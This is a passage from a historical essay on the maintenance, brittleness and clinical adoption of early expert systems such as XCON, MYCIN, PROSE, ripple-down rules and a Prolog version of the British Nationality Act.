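Digital set up a group to maintain XCON, its name for the program. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account, describes the group as mostly Digital engineers with no expertise in AI, none of whom knew OPS4. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could take over maintenance. Polit thought this handover mattered more than the program's technical success because it showed that an industrial company could maintain an AI system.

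XCON kept growing to cover new components and more kinds of computer. By the time of Polit's account, it configured all the VAX-11 computers Digital made in the United States and some orders for other machines. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the largest dated count of XCON's rules.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1980 | 772 | McDermott |
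| About a year after delivery in 1980 | About 1,000 | Polit |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The rule base grew eightfold in seven years, about 35% a year. Other sources give different totals, some because they count only part of the program. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, puts the first release at 480 rules, which is the number of McDermott's 772 that dealt directly with configuration. Of the rest, 106 printed the results and 84 only ended a subtask. McDermott noted that these 84 were, "embarrassingly enough", unnecessary, because one general rule could replace them all. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* mentions estimates of up to 6,000 rules, and the advocates of rule induction gave 8,000 without a date.

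The growth does not seem to have made XCON less accurate. In the months after its formal test, R1 configured more than 300 orders, and experts accepted about 97% of them, all but nine. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%. Neither figure is very precise, because both depend on who checks the orders and what they count as a mistake. For example, later in 1980, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders.

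Middlesex University puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year. Haigh reports that Digital boasted of more than $40 million a year, but that figure combined XCON with a related system. Digital also had a reason to report large savings, because it sold computers to people who wanted to build expert systems. Even if the true saving was half as much, XCON was worth a great deal to the company.

By 1987 Digital was writing a successor to XCON, called XCON-in-RIME. According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON performed satisfactorily, but it was hard to change. Middlesex University's account is that XCON suffered from the weaknesses of simple rule-based systems and needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation, which suggests it had stopped working. Soloway and colleagues are more likely to be right, since they wrote while the work was going on.

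In 1989, members of Digital's team reviewed ten years of lessons in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. It is unclear when or why Digital stopped using XCON. Compaq bought Digital in 1998, and by then XCON had outlasted most of the commercial systems in Gill's survey by at least several years.

### Twelve changes every working day

According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year. That is about 3,100 rules, or 12 per working day. The number of edits was probably higher, because a rule changed three times in a year counts only once.

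The number of possible interactions between rules grows much faster than the number of rules. The 772 rules of 1980 form about 300,000 pairs. Growing the rule base eightfold, to 6,200 rules, raised the number of pairs about 65-fold, to about 19 million.

Most of those 19 million pairs could never have caused trouble. If XCON still had about eight rules per subtask in 1987, only about 22,000 pairs could have competed directly. But rules in different subtasks also affect each other through what they leave in working memory. A rule that puts a board in one cabinet may leave too little room for another board several hundred steps later. The number of pairs that mattered was therefore between 22,000 and 19 million, and a maintainer had no easy way to tell which ones they were.

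Other developers had the same trouble. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, lists the complaints of people who wrote large rule-based programs. Rules became eligible to fire when they shouldn't have, or fired in an unpredictable or wrong order, and the program's behaviour was hard to change. The report attributes these problems to how programming languages chose between rules, and to how much programmers knew about that choice and could control it.

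Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They thought a major cause was that rules seldom specified their purpose. A rule that adds a cable, for example, might be correcting a faulty order or preparing for a later step. A maintainer who guesses wrong may delete it as redundant or copy it where it does harm. Clancey had found the same problem in MYCIN, where some conditions were medical evidence and others only controlled the program's questions.

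Developers sometimes added to the problem by following the advice of the time. Schoen, Smith and Buchanan (1988) recall that users of the shell EMYCIN informally shared guidelines for writing good rules, such as adding screening clauses like the age condition in MYCIN's alcoholism rule. Nobody fully understood the consequences then. In an engine that ranks rules by how specific they are, an extra condition can also change a rule's priority.

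Polit thought maintenance probably cost more than any other stage of an expert system's life. The people who maintained XCON had no time for a second system, so Digital had to train another group when it introduced XSEL, which helped sales staff put together orders. It then set up a formal training programme for maintainers, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Haigh reports that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems and the software they ran on, though the number is sometimes quoted for XCON alone. If all 59 had worked only on XCON, each would have handled about 53 changed rules a year, or roughly one a week. If only 20 had, each would have handled about 155. McDermott had written R1's first 750 rules in less than a person-year. The comparison is loose, because he was writing new rules and the later staff also had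 other duties, but a change to XCON in the late 1980s clearly took far more work than a new rule had in 1979.

### RIME: putting the order of work into the rules

Digital developed the language RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit") for XCON's successor. McDermott's rules had relied on the engine to choose special cases over general ones and to leave a subtask only when nothing remained to do. Maintainers had to know about this behavior because it was not written in the rules.

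RIME divided the work on a subtask into standard steps and required developers to assign each rule to one of them. Some rules proposed actions, others ruled out proposals or chose between them, and others carried out the chosen action. A maintainer could tell what job a rule did from its assigned step.

In the toy configurator, the same approach would work like this:

1. Rule B no longer puts the controller in the slot. It only proposes to do so, and Rule C proposes the tape interface.
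2. A new rule deals with the conflict: if a controller and a tape interface both want the last slot, choose the controller.
3. Another rule carries out the chosen proposal.

The maintainer can now add two conditions to Rule C without disturbing Rule B. The new conditions affect whether the program proposes the tape interface, but not which proposal it selects. If Digital later decides that tape drives matter more, the maintainer knows which rule to edit. The drawback is that this approach needs an extra rule, and someone has to think of the conflict before they can write it.

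According to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, so the developers also split the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise in part of the product range.

It is hard to tell how much RIME helped. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while Digital was still writing the new system, so they could not report on years of use. Two years later, in 1989, maintenance still took 59 people, though it might have taken more without RIME.

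Yen and colleagues took the idea further in a system called CLASP, where developers could choose a different way of resolving conflicts for each operation. In one example, a program displays a car's warnings when the driver's door opens. One method checks the tyre pressure and another checks the brake fluid. An engine that always picks one method would show only one warning, so the developer marks this operation "select all". For other operations, the developer can have CLASP use only the most specific method. CLASP works out which method is more specific from the definitions of the terms, so extra wording alone doesn't raise a method's priority. They demonstrated the maintenance benefits on a simple example, not on a system the size of XCON.

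### PROSE: descriptions that the computer can check

AT&T's network equipment business had the same kind of task as Digital. Its DACS IV-2000 switching system had perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations, and a full installation could cost over a million dollars. At Digital, 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast. Wright and colleagues knew about XCON's maintenance problems when they designed their own configurator, PROSE, and chose a different way to store the knowledge.

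PROSE mostly used descriptions of products instead of rules about what to do next. Its language, C-Classic, let developers define a type of equipment by its parts and their limits. One kind of shelf, for example, has seven slots. Two kinds of circuit pack share them, one to carry signals and one to monitor them. The description therefore includes this limit:

signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

When a user enters an order, PROSE finds every description that fits each item and adds everything that follows from those descriptions. If a customer wants seven signal packs with one monitoring pack, PROSE reports a contradiction because the limit is six. The user can then withdraw one choice and keep the rest of the order.

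PROSE still had some rules, but they didn't compete. Each rule belonged to a description, and all of a description's rules fired whenever an item fitted it. Rules only added facts about the item, so one rule could not use up something another needed. In the toy configurator, a C-Classic description would state that cabinet 1 cannot have more boards than slots. An order for two boards and one slot would then produce a contradiction for somebody to resolve, instead of the program silently choosing which board to leave out.

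C-Classic ran the same checks on the knowledge base itself. It caught many inconsistencies as soon as a developer compiled a change, and others during testing. Wright and colleagues compare this to ordinary programming languages that reject code that adds a number to a name. To keep the checks fast, the designers left "not" out of the language entirely and included only a limited version of "or". The team reported no major problems from these omissions.

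A consistent description can still be wrong. If a developer enters eight slots for a shelf that has seven, the mistake may not show up until someone tries to build the shelf. Because the descriptions were readable, product experts who did not know C-Classic could understand them with a little help, and they often found misunderstandings when they reviewed them with the developers. Some limits could not be worked out from the equipment because the marketing department had imposed them.

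PROSE was a success by its builders' account. Specifications for a DACS IV-2000 used to take seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, and PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. Wright and colleagues credit C-Classic with making maintenance cleaner, but they did not think any language would solve the whole problem. Product designers decided when a product changed, and the knowledge engineers had to keep up. Part of the remedy was to get the designers to warn the engineers earlier.

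### Ripple-down rules: corrections that stay in place

Compton and Jansen developed ripple-down rules from their experience with GARVAN-ES1, the thyroid system in Sydney. In this method, maintainers never edit or delete a rule. When the system makes a mistake, they add an exception beneath the rule that caused it, and the program stores the case that prompted the exception.

In one invented example, a blood test measures TSH, a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. The usual treatment, thyroxine, takes some weeks to have its full effect on the test result.

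| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Comment on the report | Case that prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Always | TSH is high | Thyroid probably underactive | Patient 1: high TSH, no medicines |
| 2 | When Rule 1 holds | Patient takes thyroxine | Dose may be too low | Patient 2: high TSH, two years on thyroxine |
| 3 | When Rule 2 holds | Treatment began less than six weeks ago | Too early to judge the dose | Patient 3: high TSH, two weeks on thyroxine |
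| 4 | When Rule 1 fails | TSH is low | Thyroid may be overactive | Patient 4: low TSH, no medicines |

The report uses the comment from the last rule whose conditions were met. Before Rule 3 existed, Patient 3 went through Rules 1 and 2 and got the comment that the dose might be too low. The specialist disagreed and supplied a better comment. The program then showed Patient 3 beside Patient 2, whose case had prompted Rule 2, and listed the differences between them. The specialist picked length of treatment from the list, and the program added Rule 3 under Rule 2.

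Patient 2 still gets the old comment, because the specialist had to choose a feature that distinguishes the two patients. Rule 4 is also unaffected, since only patients with a high TSH who take thyroxine reach Rule 3. Each case follows a single path down the tree, so the engine never has to resolve conflicts between rules.

This protection covers only the stored cases. Another patient who started treatment five weeks ago may have been getting the right comment from Rule 2 and will now get Rule 3's comment instead. The tree can also need the same exception in more than one place. The length of treatment matters just as much for a patient whose TSH is low because the dose is too high, so the specialist would have to add that exception again under Rule 4.

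Ripple-down rules are harder to read individually than MYCIN's were. Rule 2, "If the patient takes thyroxine, the dose may be too low", is bad medical advice unless the reader knows that it applies only to people with a high TSH. In exchange for some readability, maintainers could tell which cases a change might affect. This would have slowed their work if their main difficulty had been understanding individual rules.

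Compton's group reported adding about ten rules an hour to GARVAN-ES1 with the new method, compared with about two a day with the old one. That would be a fortyfold gain over an eight-hour day, though no one has enough corrections to fill every day. The group also knew the subject well by then, which must have helped.

PEIRS, a larger system, was a better test because it grew while in daily use. It added comments to pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, and a pathologist entered the rules without a knowledge engineer. It grew to roughly 2,000 to 2,400 rules. Each took about three minutes to add, for a total of 100 to 120 hours, or about three working weeks. XCON had a similar number of rules in 1983–84 and a full-time group to maintain them.

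That comparison is too favorable to PEIRS. The three minutes covers entering a correction, but not reading the reports to find mistakes or connecting the program to the laboratory's computers. Commenting on a report is also much easier to divide into separate cases than configuring a computer, where every part takes up room that another part may need. A tree that sends each case down one path to one comment would need substantial additions to handle XCON's task. Still, PEIRS shows that a rule base could pass 2,000 rules without becoming slow and expensive to change. The hospital later stopped using it for other reasons, and companies went on to sell systems built by the same method.

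### Expensive for Digital, worse for smaller owners

For Digital, maintenance was expensive but affordable. If each of the 59 staff cost the company $200,000 a year, a generous allowance for the time, the total would be about $12 million. That is less than a third of the $40 million Digital claimed to save and about half of the lower estimate of $25 million. The staff also maintained other systems whose savings are not included in either figure. Digital chose to rewrite XCON, which suggests it wanted to keep the program.

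Any program that did the same job would have needed much of the same maintenance. Digital kept changing its products, and developers had to add facts about every new disk drive to the configurator, whatever language they used. AT&T faced nearly the same rate of change with PROSE. Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional configurator before R1, so it had no cheaper program to go back to. The people who did the job by hand also had to learn about new products.

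Rules, at least in the form XCON used, probably made maintenance harder. Raj and Vargas (1993), in *Developing maintainable expert systems using case-based reasoning*, argue that the maintenance problems of ordinary software are "exacerbated" in rule-based systems. They were recommending case-based reasoning as an alternative, but the toy configurator supports their claim. In a conventional program, the programmer has to specify that the controller goes in before the tape interface, and a maintainer can find that line. In a plain rule base, the order can depend on how many conditions each rule has. Bottaci's experiments suggest that the problem came more from how the rules were organised than from the use of rules.

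Many owners in Gill's survey gave up systems that had met their objectives, which makes them the more important cases. Gill named failed handovers to maintenance and the loss of developers among the main causes. Digital took a year to learn to maintain R1, with help throughout from the university that wrote it. A company with one modest system and one developer could not easily do the same once the developer had left. The fixed cost of keeping somebody trained might exceed everything the system saved. Maintenance problems could well lead such a company to abandon its system, especially if nobody could predict the rules' combined effects, because a replacement could not then learn the job by reading them.

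The burden of maintenance could also deter buyers from adopting a system at all. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, blamed maintenance for the limited use of expert systems in law. Parliaments amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and a system that applies outdated law misleads the person relying on it. Statutes are public and often written in something close to if-then form, so lawyers had less trouble than most professions in getting the knowledge or in reading it afterwards. But they still had to find every rule affected by each amendment.

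## Failure on cases the rules did not cover

Even if every rule in an expert system is correct, the system can give bad advice on a case its builders never considered. Researchers called this weakness brittleness. A brittle system does well on the cases its rules cover and fails suddenly just outside them, without warning the user.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, blamed the brittleness of expert systems on their lack of everyday knowledge that almost everyone has. He thought they often performed very impressively within their specialities, but were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually didn't recognise their own limits. Doug Lenat later tried to supply the missing knowledge with Cyc.

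### New parts in the toy configurator

Suppose a customer orders a printer and a printer interface, and cabinet 1 has free slots. None of the toy configurator's three rules covers printers, so the engine stops and leaves the interface out. It stops the same way after finishing an order correctly, because in both cases no rule applies. A developer could fix this by adding a rule that reports any part that hasn't been placed.

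That rule would not help if the manufacturer introduced a disk drive with a built-in controller. An order for that drive would include no separate controller, so Rule A would add one and Rule B would put it in a slot. The customer would pay for a useless board, and the finished layout would look complete. Rule A was correct for every disk drive its author had seen. The author had assumed that all disk drives need a separate controller but had not written that assumption into the rule, and the engine had no other knowledge of disk drives to test it against. Bobrow and colleagues observed that systems like MYCIN often left the limits of their knowledge unstated.

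Rules also store each fact as part of a specific procedure, as McCarthy pointed out, so a program can use the fact in only one way. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. A program can use a rule about tetracycline to choose a drug, but not to work out whether the drug will act in time.

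### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's best example is MYCIN, which could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. It asked many questions about the patient but never compared one patient's infection with another's.

Suppose a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera, in the intestines. According to McCarthy, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and without urgent fluid replacement the patient would probably die of dehydration long before the two weeks were up.

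McCarthy does not discuss how MYCIN would have explained its advice if the doctor had asked, but a trace of its reasoning would probably have looked sound. It would have traced the organism's identity to the doctor's own entry ("You said so") and the choice of drug to a rule recommending tetracycline for that organism. A specialist could have checked each line and found nothing wrong, but the trace could not show that a rule about fluids was missing.

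MYCIN handled some gaps much better. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so MYCIN had no entry for the bacteria that cause it. When a user typed the name of a bacterium it lacked, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but did warn the doctor. MYCIN could not detect a situation its developers had not planned for if the user described it in words the program recognized.

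It is less clear how much harm this would have done in practice. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes for their microcomputers. Some thought so, if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of treating users as idiots, since a physician presumably knows that diarrhoea needs treatment. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he told a questioner that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any.

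This defence is fair for cholera, where the missing treatment is basic medical knowledge. It is weaker for a gap in specialist knowledge, since doctors would consult MYCIN on the matters they were unsure about.

### Why certainty factors gave little warning

MYCIN's certainty factors measured the evidence for its conclusions, not the adequacy of its advice, so a doctor could not rely on a low number to flag an unfamiliar case. Some unfamiliar cases did produce low factors, because few rules applied and there was little evidence for any organism. But if a doctor entered the cholera bacterium without qualification, it received a factor of 1, the highest possible. That factor was correct even if the advice was inadequate, because the patient did have cholera.

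The way MYCIN combined the factors could also mislead. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor was:

x + y(1 − x)

Two rules with factors of 0.6 therefore gave 0.84, and a third raised the total to about 0.94. This is reasonable if each rule uses separate evidence. But suppose one rule relies on a fever and another on chills, which often come with a fever. The chills add little new information, yet the formula still raises the factor from 0.6 to 0.84. Weak evidence can build up in the same way, so five rules with factors of only 0.3 give 0.83.

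A rule's author could prevent this by combining the fever and the chills in one rule, but would have to know that the other rule existed.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes how MYCIN's builders tested it on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

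MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written case summaries. For each case, eight specialists from other institutions rated these nine recommendations and the treatment the patient had actually received. The raters did not know who had written each prescription or that one came from a computer.

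| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
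| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first by only two ratings out of 80. It also avoided overprescribing. The hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Some of the disapproval of MYCIN's choices came from disagreement among the raters. For one patient, four of them would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four would have added a second drug.

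The evaluation by Yu and colleagues is good evidence that MYCIN was competent at choosing drugs for meningitis, but almost no evidence about its brittleness, because every patient had meningitis and MYCIN's developers had written rules for that disease. The several hundred further test cases that Yu and colleagues mention were also meningitis cases. A test of brittleness would have included some patients whose illness lay outside MYCIN's rules and checked whether it gave any sign of trouble.

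Yu and colleagues attributed part of the result to MYCIN's thoroughness. Doctors can fail to think of a rare disease, but MYCIN always checked for the diseases in its rules. Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable organism involved a single case of tuberculous meningitis, which MYCIN got right. This thoroughness did not help with diseases missing from the rules. A doctor who had watched MYCIN beat specialists on hard cases would have had good reason to trust it on the next one, even if its rules did not cover it.

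### Four diagnostic programs on 105 cases

General diagnosis is a much wider task. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), by Eta Berner and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine, tested the commercial programs Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case in each program's own vocabulary, and the program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

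The correct diagnosis appeared on the program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. The clinicians considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, and on average, the programs listed fewer than half of the diagnoses the clinicians thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the clinicians had not originally considered. The journal's editorial on the study, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the programs a C.

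A busy doctor may read only the top of a diagnostic program's list of suggestions. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that when Berner's team counted only the first five or ten suggestions, the programs included the correct diagnosis in about 35% to 45% of cases.

In a follow-up study, *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) recorded whether each patient's disease was in each program's knowledge base. In all four programs, the correct diagnosis was significantly more likely to appear on the list when the disease was in the knowledge base, since a program cannot name a disease it does not contain. But the programs still produced ranked lists for patients whose diseases were missing, and a list without the correct diagnosis looks much like one that includes it.

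The 1994 percentages combine gaps in coverage with mistakes about diseases the programs did contain, so they do not measure brittleness directly. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by testing Dxplain on 36 difficult cases whose diagnoses were all in its knowledge base. Dxplain, which its developers at Massachusetts General Hospital still maintain, left the correct diagnosis out of its top 25 in nine cases, regardless of how the researchers entered the findings.

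Feldman and colleagues could explain these failures in some detail:

- Several patients had rare diseases but only vague signs, such as fever and anaemia, and Dxplain favours common diseases when the evidence is weak.
- The profile of one blood disease lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had.
- A patient with a torn aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and Dxplain counted the long duration too heavily against the diagnosis.
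- The summary of a patient with bleeding around the brain described no classic signs and reported that a scan had found no such bleeding.

A knowledge base can therefore include a disease and still not cover a patient who has an unusual form of it, so the number of diseases it lists (over 2,680 in Dxplain) is a poor measure of how complete it is. Dxplain compares the patient's findings with stored disease profiles instead of applying rules as MYCIN did, so these results show that brittleness was not limited to if-then rules.

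### Legal rules and disputed words

Expert systems in law ran into a different limit, even where the rules were already written down. At Imperial College London, a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the logic programming language Prolog (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). She did this in two months without expert legal help. The complete version had about 500 rules, and a demonstration with about 150 ran on a small computer.

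Most of the questions the user had to answer were factual, such as when and where a person was born. But the Act also uses phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The program assumed that the person met these requirements and attached a condition to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, *if he is of good character*." The user could at least see which requirements the rules did not define, whereas the doctor with the cholera patient could not see what the rules left out.

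The program had a more hidden limit in how it handled missing information. Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, which is safe only if the program has all the relevant facts and laws. Under the Act, a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues worked through what happens if a programmer translates this in the obvious way:

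1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby does not have one.
3. It treats this conclusion as showing the contrary, and does not recognise the baby as a citizen.

This is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues avoided the problem by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, but only after someone had identified both parents.

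Philip Leith, who had criticised legal expert systems since the 1980s, thought their builders misunderstood what lawyers do. His main objection in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010) is that law develops through argument between opposing sides. He found it ludicrous to imagine two sides in court, each waving a printout showing that it had won. Leith and John Morison had interviewed barristers about their work. One said that businesses would still pay senior barristers to argue over tiny points of alcohol licensing law, even though earlier cases had defined every word of the statute. Another said that, with certain judges, knowing who would hear the case was virtually enough to predict the result.

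A developer could correct the cholera advice by adding a rule about fluids. But a definition of "good character" would not settle an argument about Peter, because the lawyers could then argue about the definition, and somebody with authority would still have to decide.

Leith's criticism does not apply equally to all legal work. Barristers mostly see disputed cases, whereas officials also handle many routine applications where the date and place of birth may decide the outcome. Sergot and colleagues had also said that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning and never intended to turn the program into a fully working system. They chose the Act partly because, in 1983, there were no court decisions on it to complicate the task.

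Leith argued that legal expert systems had never succeeded. One example was a program to help magistrates with sentencing, which never got beyond demonstrations. But Leith relied on individual examples and long experience, which cannot rule out that modest systems did routine office work.

### Whether narrow tasks avoided the problem

The usual reply to McCarthy was to choose a task so narrow and stable that few cases would fall outside the rules. Many British companies did this. Nigel Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems - a natural history*, quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who had been surprised by how many commercially interesting problems a simple system could solve. Bundy's typical example had fewer than 100 rules, ran on a personal computer and diagnosed faults in one piece of specialised hardware. Brittleness should be a small problem for such a system, because the hardware has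 a limited number of parts and a technician who replaces the wrong one usually finds out soon. However, the number of such systems is not evidence of how long companies kept them.

R1's task was narrow but far from stable. Bobrow and colleagues classified about 2,500 rules that Digital added to the original 750 or so. Nearly half refined what R1 already did, so the original rules had missed many cases even within the original task. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables.

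Digital coped by expecting mistakes. A group sorted the problem reports by cause, such as a wrong component description or a missing rule, and a particular person was responsible for correcting each type. Workers also had to build every computer that R1 configured, so they would discover a missing cable in the factory even though R1 had given no warning. A doctor, by contrast, may never learn that a treatment was wrong, because patients can recover or die for many reasons.

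Xerox's Pride system helped engineers design the paper path in copiers. Its developers assumed from the start that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they built Pride to prompt the engineer for guidance when its own suggestions did not produce an acceptable design. In one test, Pride found flaws in a design from a project then under way and proposed an alternative without them.

MYCIN's task was also narrow, but new bacteria, drugs and tests kept appearing. A narrow task makes the initial gaps in the rules easier to fill, but the rules keep covering new cases only if the task hardly changes or people notice mistakes and correct the rules, as pathologists did with PEIRS.

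### Did brittleness end working systems?

In Gill's survey, many of the systems that companies dropped had met their technical objectives, which suggests that brittleness was not the main direct reason companies dropped them. The clearest exception among the systems already described is Nokia's CabCon, whose rules covered too few kinds of cable.

Brittleness probably did more damage before systems went into regular use than afterwards. Digital almost cancelled R1 three times because people expected an expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. Shadbolt names six landmark systems, including MYCIN and R1, and notes that four never got past the prototype stage, though he does not blame brittleness. Senator also puts brittleness first in a list of technical limits that explains the lack of new projects better than the loss of working systems.

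Some systems may also have failed gradually, in a way the survey would not show. A system can cover nearly every case when its developers finish it, then cover fewer each year as products and practices change. If nobody adds rules, users get more bad answers and eventually stop consulting it. Their manager would probably report a failed handover to maintenance or a lack of user acceptance, both of which are on Gill's list. The published findings do not show how often this happened.

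### Whether readable rules helped people foresee failures

Readable rules helped most when the problem was visible in the wording. Any reader can see that deciding whether a person is "of good character" requires judgement. Writing the Nationality Act as rules also exposed a gap in the Act. If someone later identifies an abandoned baby's parents and neither qualifies, the earlier conclusion that the baby is a citizen no longer holds, but the Act has no provision for this.

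After a failure, readable knowledge also helped developers find the cause, as with the protein missing from Dxplain's disease profile.

Reading an expert system's rules was much less useful for finding missing rules in advance than for checking the existing ones. A doctor could agree with every rule in MYCIN and still not notice that it had no rule for giving fluids to a patient with cholera.

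## Users, staff and computer systems inside the organisation

MYCIN's builders planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. In 1978 they stopped work on its medical knowledge, although it chose drugs for meningitis as well as specialists did. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their account of the project, attributes the decision to what they had learned about using a program in a clinic. The builders expected hospitals to reject MYCIN, so they never offered it to one. The case is therefore better evidence of what they thought doctors would tolerate than of what doctors would have done.

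### MYCIN: up to an hour at a terminal

Another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, gives the reasons for that expectation. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. The group considered linking MYCIN to those computers but lacked the resources to do it. MYCIN also ran on a research machine that could not have given doctors reliable service. When the machine was busy, MYCIN paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour.

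Some of the delay came from the way MYCIN reasoned. Its builders chose backward chaining largely so that the program could ask for answers of one or two words and would never have to understand a doctor's own description of a patient. Backward chaining made MYCIN's reasoning easier to follow, but it also made the program more tiresome to use, because a doctor who knew a crucial fact had to wait until MYCIN asked about it. A visiting researcher, Alain Bonnet, wrote an addition called BAOBAB that accepted a description at the start, but it never worked well enough to go into MYCIN.

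The builders had evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed quite satisfied with their own choices. Even a faster computer would not have solved this problem, because doctors who saw no need for advice were unlikely to spend half an hour getting it.

Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, who had supplied much of MYCIN's medical knowledge, were also leaving Stanford just when the program needed rules for more kinds of infection. Funding for those rules was hard to find once the program was already large and competent. The builders had lost enthusiasm too, because they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and wanted to work on them in a new system. They thought they could have run a clinical trial despite these problems, since MYCIN was working and a trial would have taken little extra effort. They decided against it mainly because they expected doctors to find MYCIN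 too much trouble to use. Within five years MYCIN's knowledge was badly out of date, because a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

MYCIN's builders report no complaint that doctors could not understand it, and they expected its explanations to make it more acceptable. Opacity may have played a small, indirect part in the decision if the builders wanted to start again partly because MYCIN's rules mixed different kinds of knowledge. In that case, the opacity was a problem for the builders, not the doctors.

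MYCIN's builders did not give legal liability as a reason for stopping, though later accounts sometimes add it. It was unclear who would be responsible if a doctor followed bad advice from a program, so liability might well have become a problem if anyone had tried to sell MYCIN.

Interweave Consulting (2017), a blog, quotes an objection to the usual explanation: hospitals now keep electronic records and have plenty of computing power, yet they hardly use MYCIN's successors. This is a fair argument against blaming only typing and slow machines, but it does not count against the builders' other reason, that doctors saw no need for the advice. The objection also assumes that a hospital with electronic records will let another program read them.

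### ONCOCIN: replacing a form instead of adding a task

The same group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. Before designing it, they studied how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Doctors there already recorded each patient's test results and drug doses on a paper form, and ONCOCIN put that form on a screen. The doctor spent 5 to 7 minutes entering the data on a special 21-key pad while a separate program worked out the treatment.

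Doctors began using ONCOCIN in May 1981, and the builders changed it in response to their complaints:

- The program interrupted doctors to ask for extra information, so the builders moved those questions to a later part of the form.
- It asked doctors to justify even tiny changes of dose, such as rounding to the nearest pill size. The builders set a range for each drug within which it accepted a change without comment.
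- Doctors asked whether it could print a progress note for each visit. This saved them from dictating one, and the program immediately became more attractive.

ONCOCIN also displayed a short reason for each dose it recommended. Its builders still believed in explaining its advice, but their main lesson was that a program should fit the daily routine and take no extra time.

The clinic's experience with ONCOCIN is only modest evidence for that lesson. When the builders wrote about the system, it covered few patients and treatment plans, and a data manager had to be available whenever it was running. They also did not try a version without explanations, so we cannot tell from this clinic how much the explanations contributed.

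### CONFIG: accurate orders that salespeople did not need

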